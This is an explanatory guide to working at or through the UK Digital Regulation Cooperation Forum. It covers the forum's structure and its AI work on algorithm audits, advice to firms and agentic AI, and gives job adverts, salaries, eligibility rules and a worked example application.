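# The UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum as a career route in AI regulation

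## What the DRCF is and who employs its staff

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary body that four UK regulators set up to coordinate their work on digital services, including artificial intelligence. The four are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The DRCF has a chief executive, a small full-time staff and a published programme of projects, but no legal powers. Its staff hold their jobs with, or through, one of the four regulators, not with the DRCF itself.

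The UK has left AI mostly to its existing regulators, each of which applies the law it already enforces to AI in its field. A 2023 government white paper and a 2025 action plan set out this "sector led" approach, according to the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. But one AI product can fall within several regulators' fields at once.

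### One purchase, four regulators

*DRCF*, an explainer by Rijo (2026) for the trade site PPC Land, outlines what each member regulates. The CMA enforces competition and consumer law across the economy. Since January 2025 it has also been able to designate the most powerful technology firms as having "strategic market status" and impose remedies on them, for instance when they favour their own products. The FCA supervises financial services, including payments, loans and investments sold online. The Information Commission enforces data protection law and the rules on cookies and tracking, for public bodies as well as companies. Ofcom regulates broadcasting and telecoms and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, search services and services where users see each other's content.

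Most documents about the DRCF call the Information Commission the ICO. It was the Information Commissioner's Office until 30 September 2026, when it became a body headed by a board under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its functions stayed the same. The new name is not yet used consistently. The web page for the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, has "Information Commission's Office (ICO)", while the DRCF (2026) page for a letter to ministers on 16 November has "Information Commission (ICO)". A search for jobs there may need to include both the old and new names.

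A consumer might tell a personal AI agent, an AI system that acts for them, to find and buy cheaper home insurance.

The agent starts by reading the user's current policy, some emails and perhaps bank details. This is all personal data, so the firm behind the agent must tell the user what happens to it and may use only what the task needs. If software alone makes a decision with serious consequences for the user, such as whether they can pay in instalments on credit, data protection law can also require meaningful human involvement. The Information Commission oversees these rules.

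Next the agent compares offers on several insurers' sites. A service that searches "more than one website or database" can count as a search service under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, including fraud, and Ofcom would oversee its compliance.

When the agent recommends a policy and arranges the purchase, it may be carrying out an activity that requires FCA authorisation. The firm may also come under the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers and avoid foreseeable harm. The CMA has an interest from when the user signs up. The agent's terms must be fair, and its supplier must not mislead people about what the agent does. Steering the user away from a rival's better offer can also be a consumer law problem.

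This example adapts a case that the DRCF works through, in which the agent is a large retailer's shopping assistant that might recommend store credit or insurance. Ofcom's role is the least certain part, because the DRCF cautions in a footnote that whether an agent's search tool falls under the Act depends on the facts.

A real launch supports this. Meta released a personal AI agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) named data protection and financial services as other regimes relevant to such products. It also invited the public to report problems with consumer protection, privacy or payments, but did not mention online safety. That same morning, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of firms and technology providers. So for the insurance buyer, data protection and consumer law certainly apply,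 the FCA's rules probably do, and Ofcom's might.

### A forum without powers

The Muse launch also shows that the powers lie with the individual regulators. All four prepared for the launch together through the DRCF, and Meta made its terms and conditions fairer to UK consumers after talks with the CMA. The CMA can itself decide whether a firm has broken consumer law, and can fine it. The DRCF could not have threatened Meta with a penalty, because it makes no rules and takes no enforcement decisions.

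It cannot give orders to its members either. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the chief executives of the four regulators have to agree unanimously on the forum's strategy, policy and workplan. Even a unanimous decision does not override what an individual regulator decides, and it cannot "direct or compel" one. (A House of Lords committee proposed statutory powers in 2021, and the government turned the idea down.)

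The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom published the DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum launch document* (2020) on 1 July 2020, though the terms of reference date the forum's founding to June. Its text, the DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, describes the new forum as "not a decision-making body". According to the document, the three regulators wanted to keep their approaches coherent because they were all about to have more to do with the same platforms. The government was minded to make Ofcom the regulator of online harms, the ICO had a code on children's data before Parliament, and the CMA was leading a taskforce on digital markets. The FCA was initially an observer and became a full member in April 2021, according to its *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* page.

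### Who runs it

The four chief executives set the DRCF's direction and meet every quarter. They elect one of themselves as chair for a year. In the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), Nikhil Rathi of the FCA hands the role to Sarah Cardell of the CMA. Her one-year term would have ended in spring 2026, but she was still chair that May, according to an Institute for Government explainer that Rijo cites. A handover may have followed, so applicants should check before naming the chair in a cover letter.

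The DRCF has its own chief executive, separate from those of the four regulators. Kate Jones held the post in April 2025 and still held it in November 2026. The regulators' four chief executives choose the DRCF's chief executive unanimously for an initial two-year term, and the appointee answers to all four.

Below that level, "DRCF directors" are senior people in each regulator who answer to their own chief executive, not managers inside the DRCF. They make sure their regulator's priorities get into the plan, help find staff for it, and settle disagreements that people lower down could not.

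For a job seeker, the most important distinction is between the core team and the project teams. The core team, which older documents call the secretariat, works full time for the DRCF chief executive. Its jobs have their own titles, such as Head of Innovation and Governance, the title given for Sarah Meyers when the DRCF quoted her in its announcement of an innovation service for firms working on AI agents. The project teams consist of experts at the four regulators who do much of the substantive work while keeping their ordinary jobs. The DRCF describes the core team's role as supporting them. Some projects involve only two of the four regulators.

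### The working year

Each autumn the DRCF issues a call for input, a public request for views on where the regulators should work together. In 2023 it ran from November to December. In 2024 it opened on 1 October, and the DRCF invited individuals as well as organisations to reply, so a person who hopes to work there can send in a response. People answer in writing or attend roundtables. The DRCF (2025) marked in that year's workplan where it had taken up suggestions from the replies.

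The DRCF chief executive is responsible for turning the replies into a plan, since the terms of reference give that person the job of developing the programme of work, though the core team presumably does the reading and drafting. The directors advise from their own regulators' side, and the four regulators' chief executives then agree the workplan, which they have to publish by the end of April. The sixth workplan came out on 27 April 2026, and its new projects include research into consumer attitudes to AI risks (DRCF, 2026).

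Once the plan is published, more of the work moves to the regulators. Every project has a sponsor, a senior person at one of the regulators, who agrees which staff will work on it, advises the project lead and checks the quality of what the team produces. The sponsor also has to keep the core team informed about progress and any problems. The core team also keeps the accounts and reports on spending every quarter.

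The DRCF has a Horizon Scanning and Emerging Technology team, which studies technologies before they cause regulatory problems. The DRCF says it produced *The Future of Agentic AI* by doing desk research, writing scenarios of how AI agents might develop, and holding workshops where subject experts from the four regulators examined the scenarios. It also used responses from firms, academics and civil society groups to a public call for views in autumn 2025. On a project like this, a member of the DRCF's own team would spend a good deal of time getting specialists from four organisations to comment on the same draft. A specialist in one of the regulators might see only the workshops and the passages on their own area of law.

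The DRCF publishes its annual report on the year just finished alongside the next workplan. Its current three-year vision covers 2024 to 2027, so the workplan due in April 2027 will be the first after it. Someone who applies this winter therefore cannot know from published documents what the DRCF will be working on by the summer.

### Headcount, money and contracts

The DRCF's core team is small. Jones put it at 16 people in the DRCF annual report of April 2025. In May 2026, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank, gave a figure of "around 20 full-time staff". That figure comes second-hand, through Rijo; a repost, Society Speaks' *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (2026), credits the original explainer to Daniel Howes and Matthew Gill. The difference may not reflect growth, because the two figures may not cover the same people and "around 20" is a round number.

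Some DRCF staff are on secondment, a temporary posting during which their own regulator still employs them. The rest are employed through arrangements with Ofcom, which also provides much of the DRCF's back-office support.

Under its terms of reference, the DRCF is neither a statutory body nor an incorporated one. It therefore has no legal personality of its own in English law and cannot sign employment contracts, so another organisation has to employ its staff.

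The DRCF's four members split its budget equally unless they all agree otherwise. The ICO's share for 2022–23 was £81,754, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Four equal shares would come to about £327,000, which would pay for few staff. But the ICO's share excluded the three staff it seconded to the DRCF that year and paid for itself. They almost certainly cost the ICO more than its cash share, so a large part of what a member contributes is staff.

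The members seem to get a fair return. The DRCF estimates that doing AI research jointly in 2024/25 "likely saved each regulator £200k", more than twice the ICO's cash contribution two years earlier. The estimate deserves some caution because the DRCF is assessing its own value.

People who work at the DRCF are employed by a regulator, and their pay, grade and pension depend on which one. Two people doing similar work in the core team may well be on different terms. An advertisement with the DRCF's name at the top may not make the employer obvious, so it is worth finding out early which regulator it is.

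The headcount also understates how many people do DRCF work, because it leaves out the project teams. Their members applied for ordinary jobs at the CMA, the FCA, the Information Commission or Ofcom and came to a joint project from there. The core team has only about 20 posts, some of them filled by secondees from the regulators, so an outsider may have a better chance of doing this work by joining one of the four regulators first.

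The choice of employer would matter most if a member left the DRCF or the forum closed. Any member can leave by giving notice of three months or until the end of the current workplan, whichever is longer, and the four members can close the forum if they all agree. A secondee would still have an employer to go back to. For someone Ofcom had hired only to work for the DRCF, what happened next would depend on their contract, so they should ask about this before signing.

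## The AI work: audits, advice to firms and joint positions

The DRCF's AI work nearly always ends in a document, such as a discussion paper, an answer to a firm's question or a letter to ministers. The work behind these documents varies a good deal, and algorithm auditing is the most technical part. The forum develops ideas about audit methods and policy, while the four regulators, which have legal powers to demand data and code from firms, carry out the audits.

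### Auditing an algorithm

An algorithmic audit checks an algorithmic system's governance, behaviour or construction against a stated standard. The DRCF (2022) started a workstream on algorithms in 2021, which led to two discussion papers in spring 2022. One covered the benefits and harms of algorithms. According to a summary on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, that paper also raised the idea of helping firms understand what a human operator can and cannot add to an automated process. The other, the DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), distinguishes governance, empirical and technical audits.

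Suppose a lender uses a model to score credit applications. The model recommends accepting or declining each one, and an employee confirms the decision.

A governance audit starts with the lender's policies, its records of who approved what, and its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data the model uses. The auditor checks whether these meet the rules and whether staff follow them. Under the FCA's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior people in financial firms are accountable for their areas even when software makes the decisions, so the auditor would ask who is accountable for this model. The auditor would also check whether the employee really reviews the model's recommendations. If the logs show that the employee overturned only 3 of 5,000, the review may be a formality. The report covers controls and responsibilities, but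 it can miss the most important problem, because a well-documented model can still treat people unfairly.

An empirical audit tests what the model does. An auditor with access to the system runs a set of test applications through it and compares the results for different groups. Without access, the auditor can pose as a series of customers with chosen characteristics and apply through the live website. If the model approves 70% of applicants from one ethnic group and 58% from another, and the gap remains among people with similar incomes and debts, the lender needs to explain it. But outputs alone rarely show what causes a gap or how to fix it, so the DRCF suggests that regulators could treat an empirical audit as a first step before a technical one.

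In a technical audit, the auditor examines the training data, the code and how the developers built the model, and may interview them. Here the auditor might find that the model relies heavily on postcodes and that the training data included few borrowers from some areas. The auditor would also check the loss function (the formula that defines what counts as an error during training) and any controls against bias. This takes time and specialist staff. The DRCF thought a deep technical audit might suit medical screening but would be unnecessary in most contexts.

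Regulators had already used some of these methods by 2022. The CMA had used digital "mystery shoppers" to learn how people use price comparison tools. Australia's competition regulator had inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. One case can need more than one method. When the CMA investigated Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of changes to advertising technology in the Chrome browser, Google agreed to appoint a trustee to check its internal processes. It also agreed to work with the CMA to test the technology's effects on, for instance, publishers' revenue.

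Even a thorough audit describes a model only at one point in time. Developers may retrain a model weekly or even daily, and a new version can introduce biases the auditor had ruled out. Some models also adapt to each user on the user's own device, or react to other algorithms in ways an isolated test cannot reproduce. Personal AI agents are probably even harder to audit, because they follow open-ended instructions and interact with websites the auditor does not control.

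The DRCF was also worried about the market for outside auditors. Except in highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could set up as an auditor, and there were no agreed standards for what an audit had to cover. Academics and non-profit groups often could not access the systems they wanted to study. Even when an audit found harm, the people affected had no good way to seek redress.

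The DRCF considered several remedies. Regulators could advise firms on when to commission an audit, help to develop standards, secure better access for auditors, and make sure somebody acts on the findings. They could also accredit outside auditors to certify systems. Certification could cover far more systems than regulators have the staff to inspect, but a regulator that relies on it gives up some control over each check. The DRCF leaned towards using outside audits to supplement regulators' own work rather than replace it. None of this was policy, as a note at the top of the paper states.

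The regulators then asked for comments until 8 June 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulators seek input on algorithmic processing and auditing* (2022). The DRCF's *Response to call for input submissions* reports 31 replies. By September 2023, the four regulators were sharing technical knowledge and planning more work on the market for outside auditors, according to the DRCF's blog post *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023).

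People now often discuss such audits as part of AI assurance, the wider set of methods and services for showing that an AI system meets stated requirements. The DRCF mentions neither audits nor assurance in its published summary of the 2026/27 workplan, though it promises to keep building the regulators' internal capability. On that evidence, the 2022 proposals seem to have done more for skills inside the regulators than for a public system of accredited auditors. The regulators' own technical and assurance teams are therefore a sensible first place to look for work auditing algorithms. In 2022 the ICO's Assurance team was already trying out an AI toolkit in what the DRCF called "friendly audits".

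### Advice to firms

The AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that opened in April 2024, gave firms free, informal advice on questions that concerned at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports the results, drawing on an independent evaluation by the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services and the regulators' own reflections.

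A small company might have an app that uses AI to read people's bank statements and recommend savings accounts. On the application form, the company would describe the app and the regulatory problem it faces. It would have to show that the app is innovative, uses AI or digital technology, benefits the public and falls within the fields of two or more DRCF members. The app might well qualify, since both the ICO and the FCA would have an interest in it.

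Next, the Hub's Project Group, made up of policy and legal specialists from the regulators, talks to the company to clarify its question. The group began doing this earlier in the process as the pilot went on, because some applicants did not understand the rules well enough to know what to ask. One regulator, perhaps the FCA in this case, then leads the drafting, and the ICO's specialists contribute on data protection. Both regulators must approve the answer before the company sees it. The advice is not binding, and the DRCF may publish an anonymised case study for other firms to learn from.

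The Hub aimed to answer within 56 days, but drafting was slow and accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. Each regulator had its own procedure for approving advice and its own view of how much risk to accept, and some were still developing their policy on the matters firms asked about. Meetings with applicants were also hard to schedule. Sharing rough drafts earlier helped the group find disagreements before the text was nearly finished. A board made up of directors from the regulators and the central DRCF met every two weeks to settle problems.

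The Hub received 30 applications in the year. It gave nine organisations a full response and 11 partial help. The other 10 did not meet the criteria or dropped out, for example by not replying. The Hub also published eight case studies. Most applications came from small or very small businesses. Awareness was low at first, and a marketing campaign with 3.1 million LinkedIn impressions helped to raise the number of applications, though the total remained modest.

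The pilot cost £1,269,248 including set-up, or about £63,000 for each organisation that got any help. Staffing accounted for roughly four fifths of the running costs. A longer-lived service could spread the set-up costs over more cases, and the regulators got better at drafting together. Firms told the evaluators that the advice had saved them time and money, and one made the UK a priority market after receiving it. But these reports come from a handful of firms that got the help free, so they are weak evidence that the service was worth its cost.

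The evaluators recommended keeping the Hub and adding other services, such as "regulatory sprints" on a theme. They also suggested sorting simple questions from complex ones and writing a plain-language style guide. The DRCF moved towards themed work with its Thematic Innovation Hub, whose first series was about AI agents. Staff on a project like this spend less time answering individual firms' questions and more time running sessions and drawing general lessons from them.

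In the first series, the DRCF heard that firms found privacy requirements time-consuming to work through, and that start-ups and sole traders in particular wanted clearer guidance. *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), a summary of a DRCF blog post by the regulatory news service MLex, reports that firms also asked the regulators to coordinate and to write outcome-based rules that set different expectations for different levels of autonomy.

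This format reaches more firms than the Hub does, but its answers are less specific. The participants also have their own interests, which staff have to allow for when they summarise what "industry" wants. For example, the DRCF quotes praise for the series from a director of government affairs at the software company Salesforce, whose job is to deal with regulators and politicians.

### Research on consumers

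The DRCF also researches what the public wants from AI. For a study that the DRCF lists under July 2024, the FCA and the CMA hired the agency Thinks Insight & Strategy to examine how consumers use and understand generative AI, and how they might use it when they need financial or debt advice.

On a project like that, the agency would talk to the consumers, while the regulators' staff would write the brief, question the methods and work out what the findings mean for their rules. The findings can become outdated quickly. People questioned in 2024 about chatbots and debt advice had little experience of agents that can move their money, so they may now behave differently from how they expected to.

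The newer project, "Consumer interest and AI", comes from the 2026/27 workplan, which pairs research into consumer attitudes to AI risks with a review of the regulatory measures for managing them. The DRCF asked for evidence by 2 September in its *Call for Input* (2026) and said respondents could ask to attend discussions it would hold later in the year. The stated aim is to inform the policy debate on reducing the risks, so the work might lead to proposals as well as survey findings.

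Each of the four regulators already studies consumers and AI in its own field, so a joint project could easily repeat what one of them has done. The DRCF says it keeps in touch with them about this. A new DRCF Research Lab is meant to go further by coordinating the four research agendas and supporting a yearly programme. The lab will be useful if it gets the regulators to plan studies together before commissioning them, but it will add little to the DRCF's existing online research library if it only collects finished reports.

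Researchers also have to explain their subject to politicians. The DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* describes a briefing in Parliament at which the CMA's Karen Croxson argued that consumers will benefit from AI assistants only if they trust the assistants to act in their interests. Some of the research concerns the regulators themselves. In June 2026 the DRCF (2026) published lessons from sessions in which the four regulators compared how they use generative AI in their own work.

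### Joint positions on AI agents

The regulators' work on AI agents began with the call for views in autumn 2025 and the Thematic Innovation Hub sessions. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reported in *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* that the regulators planned to publish results from the call in January 2026, then a broader report on the long-term implications for regulation. That report, *The Future of Agentic AI*, came out in March.

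The DRCF counts an AI system as agentic if it can plan and carry out a task, not just respond to a query. Because that covers a wide range of products, the paper sets out five levels of autonomy, which the law firm Ashurst lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An operator completes a limited task, such as processing an expense claim, once somebody has authorised it. Collaborators and autonomous actors start and coordinate multi-step work with little human approval.

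In March the DRCF placed most practical uses at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels largely theoretical. That assessment no longer held by the end of 2026, when AI agents were regularly doing long tasks with little supervision, alone or in teams. Foresight work usually fails this way, and someone who does it can expect parts of a paper to be out of date within months.

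The paper was meant to encourage debate, but lawyers still read it for hints of what regulators will expect. *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, draws on it to advise firms to keep records that an auditor can check, decide in advance when an agent must defer to a person, and give the agent access only to the data it needs. It also advises them to tell consumers plainly that they are dealing with an agent. The commentary notes that the paper does not consider the contractual issues.

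The four regulators then set out a shared legal position in a joint statement on 30 October 2026. They explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents, what work they already had under way and how they would continue to work together. Staff drafting a statement like this have to find wording that is accurate under four bodies of law. The risk is that they agree only on general principles, from which a firm can learn little about its own product.

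The statement that existing law applies to agents is also in some tension with what the DRCF had published in April. In MLex's summary, the DRCF warned then that agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control. Both can be true, because existing law can apply without being enough. For example, a firm may have to obey consumer law while it remains unclear who should pay when an agent makes a bad purchase.

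On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the minister for AI and the secretaries of state responsible for digital policy and for business. The DRCF describes the letter as an update on the regulators' joint work and on what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. The regulators also complained that, although some firms had approached them early, engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The digital government specialist Loosemore (2026) quotes this passage in *Latest Agentic Score*.

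Loosemore approved of the regulators' firmness and criticised the government for having no comparable position. The regulators' main concern is harm to consumers, but people will also use agents to deal with public services, where mistakes can be serious and hard to correct. As far as Loosemore knew, nobody senior in government had published a plan for this. Staff who work on a joint letter can raise a problem with ministers, but they cannot solve it if it lies outside the four regulators' remits.

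The launch of Meta's Muse on 24 November tested the joint position on a real product. The CMA had been in talks with Meta for "several weeks", since Meta told it of the plan to launch. That is not long for this kind of work, considering that the AI and Digital Hub never answered an accepted application in under three months. The regulators' expectations that day were more specific than a general reminder that the law applies:

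- The CMA wants suppliers to explain an agent's limits and risks when people sign up and again while they use it. Users must be able to control easily what the agent can access and how far it acts alone. The terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.
- The Information Commission told Meta that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The wider public presumably includes people who never signed up but whose messages sit in a user's inbox.
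- The FCA expects technology companies to work out whether their agents provide regulated services, such as financial advice or payments, and to contact regulators if so. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company, as The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports. The FCA addressed its expectations to social media platforms as well as to financial firms.

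Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, under which the Information Commission will examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. The CMA is reviewing how Muse works in practice and has said it will act if it has concerns. The public can use the online form to report problems with other agents as well as Muse. Staff at the regulators will have to read these reports, decide which of the four regulators each problem concerns, and judge whether a run of similar complaints justifies an investigation.

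## Getting in: vacancies, secondments and the graduate scheme

The DRCF does not recruit through its own website. The DRCF's recruitment page mentions roles in data science, policy, economics and law, then links to the four regulators' careers pages. (The FCA's page about the DRCF sends job seekers back to the DRCF site, so it is quicker to go straight to the FCA's careers page.)

There are four ways in. The most open to outsiders is an ordinary job in a regulator's AI or digital team. The next most open is a core team post that a regulator advertises externally, and then a graduate programme, which has a short application window. Secondments are mostly for people who already work at a regulator.

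### An ordinary job in an AI or digital team

Anyone who meets the nationality and security rules can apply for these jobs, and the regulator is the employer. Some involve the DRCF from the start. For example, in December 2025 the ICO advertised for a *Principal Policy Adviser* in its AI Policy team. The adviser would be the ICO's policy contact for the DRCF, brief the Commissioner, and work on the ICO's strategy for AI and biometrics.

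For that post, the ICO wanted someone who had led AI projects from start to finish, could interpret legislation and understood AI's effects on people. The requirements were lower for the ICO's two *Senior Policy Officer* posts in the same team, for which applications closed in October 2025. Applicants needed relevant experience, from work or study, and had to have dealt with complex information such as legislation. A background in policy, regulation, technology or law was an advantage. The ICO assessed applicants' writing, judgement and negotiating skills at interview.

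There are technical jobs too. The ICO's *Principal Technology Advisor* post of September 2025 required expert knowledge of machine learning. Its *Head of AI (Regulatory Policy and Supervision)* post, which closed in March 2026, required experience of recruiting and managing a data science or AI team. The CMA's *Data Scientist* and *Lead Data Scientist* vacancies of 2025 were in a directorate where data scientists work with engineers, technologists and behavioural scientists.

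Someone who wants to audit algorithms might look first at Ofcom. Its *Technology Policy Manager* (2026) posts were in a team that studies how to assess and audit online services' AI systems, and Ofcom listed AI auditing and assurance among several relevant specialisms. The team works on online safety, so staff may see distressing material. Ofcom offers them psychological screening and specialist therapy.

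The CMA tells candidates what it will assess. In February 2026 it assessed applicants for a data engineer post on coding, data engineering and four civil service "behaviours" (standard descriptions of how staff should work), including "Delivering at Pace". It would help candidates to prepare a real example of each behaviour. For an undated vacancy, *Data Scientist at Competition Markets Authority*, it used the government's skills framework for junior data scientists, which anyone can read before applying.

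| Post | Advertised | Salary | Possible extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO Senior Policy Officer, AI Policy | September 2025 | £42,593–£48,245 | Progression to £54,317 |
| CMA Data Scientist | January 2025 | £46,000–£49,950 | Allowance of up to £4,750 |
| CMA Data Engineer | February 2026 | £49,400 | None given |
| ICO Principal Technology Advisor, AI | September 2025 | £55,591–£62,974 | Progression to £70,907 |
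| ICO Principal Policy Adviser, AI Policy | December 2025 | £57,815–£65,021 | Progression to £73,211 |
| CMA Lead Data Scientist | Late 2025 | £61,575–£69,238 | None given |
| ICO Head of AI | Early 2026 | £72,146–£81,952 | Progression to £92,273 |

The ICO and the CMA also paid about 29% of salary into a civil service pension. ICO pay has risen since some of these adverts. A *Senior Policy Officer* vacancy in another ICO team had a starting salary of £44,297 in May 2026. The surviving copies of Ofcom's adverts list a grade ("Senior Associate" for the Technology Policy Manager) but no salary, so applicants would need to ask Ofcom.

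Many of these jobs do not require living in London. The CMA advertised its data science posts in Belfast, Cardiff, Edinburgh, London and Manchester. The ICO offered hybrid work from a similar set of cities. According to its *Principal Policy Adviser* advert of April 2026, its Wilmslow office is due to move to central Manchester on 28 September.

Contracts vary even within one advert. One of the two Senior Policy Officer posts was permanent and the other ran until March 2027, when the Principal Policy Adviser's contract also ends. Two other Principal Policy Adviser posts at the ICO, advertised in November 2025, were for up to six and up to 12 months. Ofcom had one permanent and one 12-month Technology Policy Manager post, and treated applicants who stated no preference as open to either. The Information Commission will soon have to decide whether to extend, refill or drop the posts that end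 in March, so this winter is a good time to watch its careers page.

### Nationality and security rules

The ICO's AI jobs were "broadly open" to UK and Irish nationals and to Commonwealth nationals with the right to work in the UK. They were also open to EU, Swiss, Norwegian, Icelandic and Liechtenstein nationals with settled or pre-settled status, and to some others, including certain Turkish nationals. An Australian on a UK work visa could therefore probably apply, but an American on the same visa appears not to be eligible.

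The CMA also has nationality requirements for data scientists. Ofcom's adverts for the core team and the Technology Policy Manager role listed none, but applicants still need the right to work in the UK. The FCA's rules may differ, so candidates should check them before applying.

New ICO staff must pass a criminal record check and the government's baseline security checks. The Head of AI also needed Security Check (SC) clearance, which involves more thorough vetting. The ICO and Ofcom guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum or essential criteria, and the ICO does the same for applicants from ethnic minorities.

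### Core team posts open to outsiders

Two old adverts show roughly what the regulators have wanted from outside recruits to the core team. Both are available only as copies on job boards, and the next advert may be quite different.

In January 2022 the ICO was recruiting a *Delivery Manager* for what was then called the DRCF secretariat. The Delivery Manager would keep the workplan's projects on course, deal with risks to them and broker joint positions among the four regulators. The job was based in Wilmslow or London, with some home working, and had a starting salary of £49,549. After two years at the DRCF, the person would move to a permanent ICO role. The ICO did not specify which role, so it would have been worth asking at the interview.

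Ofcom's *DRCF Communications Strategy Manager* vacancy closed in February 2025. The London post, at Senior Associate grade, was for an Ofcom employee who would work in the DRCF's core team and keep links with a "home" team in Ofcom's communications department. The manager would run the DRCF's communications strategy, website and social media, and chair a network of communications staff from the four regulators. The advert gives no salary, end date or indication of what would follow the post.

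The ICO wanted a degree or equivalent experience, project management qualifications, at least three years of running projects and knowledge of digital regulation. Ofcom set no such formal conditions and looked for people who had led communications in complicated policy settings. Both employers wanted evidence that candidates could get work done across several organisations and negotiate with senior people. That makes sense, because core team staff do not manage the specialists they depend on at the regulators.

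Two later Ofcom adverts were also for jobs in communications and public affairs. The *Public Policy Associate* (2025) was a permanent Ofcom post, working as the DRCF's Engagement Manager with government and Parliament. Ofcom wanted experience of working with both and a strong understanding of how digital policy is made. Applications for the *Media Relations Manager (DRCF, Digital markets and AI)* (2026), also a permanent post, closed in May 2026. The job covered publicity for both the DRCF and Ofcom's own work on AI and digital markets, and familiarity with AI was only "an advantage".

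These four core team adverts were for one project manager and three people in communications or public affairs. The core team's technology research presumably needs specialists too, but the regulators may find them among their own staff. An AI researcher could wait a long time for a suitable core team vacancy.

In its 2026 advert, Ofcom described the core team as "made up of secondees", even though it was recruiting from outside for a permanent job in that team. So "secondee" in a DRCF advert can simply mean someone a regulator employs and lends to the forum.

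### Graduate schemes and internships

The DRCF has a cross-regulator graduate scheme, but graduates probably cannot apply to it directly. In 2024/25 it arranged for graduates at one member regulator to go on secondment to another, or to the DRCF itself. The DRCF's *2025/26 Workplan* (2025) describes the forum's role as "supporting regulator graduate schemes", which suggests that a graduate first has to get onto a regulator's own programme.

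It is unclear whether these secondments still happen. The DRCF's summary of its *Workplan 2026/27* (2026) does not mention graduates, and neither does the summary of the 2025/26 report on its *Annual Reports* page.

The ICO's own graduate scheme took applications for a September 2026 start. It lasts two years, with four six-month placements in different parts of the organisation, and graduates have a permanent contract from the beginning. Applicants needed at least a 2:2 degree in any subject, or to be on track for one, and the right to work in the UK without sponsorship. They had three weeks, from 23 February to 15 March, to send a CV and answer the application questions. The next stages were a short online interview and then an assessment centre with a presentation, a group exercise and another interview.

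The ICO's example placements are in regulatory policy, regulatory delivery and a strategy or support team. None is at another regulator or the DRCF, though the ICO says the list is incomplete. A candidate who wants a DRCF secondment should ask whether one is possible before accepting an offer.

Students can get in earlier. The ICO, with Manchester Metropolitan University, offered 12-month placements starting in September 2026, including one in its innovation and AI work for students of subjects such as AI or digital business. The UK Regulators' Network (UKRN), through which regulators in fields from energy to finance work together, runs a four-week summer internship that includes time with many of its members. UKRN's *Annual Delivery Plan 2026-27* (2026) reports 177 applications for 2026, about seven times as many as the year before, when the programme had two interns.

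### Secondments and mentoring

A secondment to the core team or to another regulator suits someone who already works at one of the four regulators and is happy to return there afterwards. The DRCF said in its 2025/26 workplan that it helps arrange secondments between its members and with "wider organisations".

The published documents do not give a standard length for a DRCF secondment. A secondee may have a right to return to their employer but not to their old post, so before agreeing they should get written confirmation of the end date and of what the home team will do with that post.

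A few people have come from elsewhere. Two British Academy research fellows were due to join the DRCF for a year in 2025/26 to strengthen its research. So far UKRN is only discussing with the government how to bring more people from industry into regulators on secondment, but this could eventually help someone at a technology company or a bank.

Staff at the regulators can also join the Digital Skills Mentoring Programme, which the DRCF runs with UKRN. It pairs people from different regulators so they can learn technical and policy skills from each other. It had 37 participants in spring 2025. By April 2026 a second cycle was under way with about 30 pairs, or about 60 people if nobody was in two pairs.

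The programme therefore continued after its pilot, but it may not grow much. UKRN's staff has fallen from seven to five, and it has paused new careers projects while continuing existing ones. For a new policy officer at, say, the Information Commission, a mentor at the FCA would be a good source of news about joint projects and upcoming secondments.

### A worked application

Beth is an invented candidate who has spent three years researching AI policy at a think tank. She has a master's degree in public policy and has written about AI in lending. For the last 14 months she has managed projects, including a report that her think tank produced with a university and a consumer charity. The table compares her record with the ICO's 2022 criteria for the Delivery Manager role.

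| What the ICO wanted | What Beth can show | Gap and how to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant degree, or experience at graduate level | A master's in public policy | None |
| Formal project management qualifications | Nothing | Take a short PRINCE2 or Agile course, and give the exam date if she has not sat it yet |
| At least three years of managing projects or programmes | 14 months | Add earlier projects only if she really ran them; otherwise she needs more time |
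| Delivery of several projects under difficult constraints | One report, finished on time after the funder moved the deadline forward by two months | Ask to run two projects at once, and keep a record of what she had to cut or delay |
| Work across organisations or in complex settings | The joint report | None |
| Getting results through other people | Coordinated two freelance researchers | Supervise an intern or a small team, and set up regular progress reviews |
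| Negotiation and good relationships | Got the university and the charity to agree on a disputed recommendation | None, if she explains how she did it |
| Knowledge of digital regulation | Data protection and some financial regulation | Learn the basics of online safety and competition law by working through the DRCF's joint statement on AI agents |

Beth clearly meets three of the eight criteria and partly meets four. She could get the missing qualification fairly quickly by taking a course, but no course can replace the 22 months of project management experience she lacks. If she describes her three years of research as three years of project management, an interviewer will probably find out by asking about budgets.

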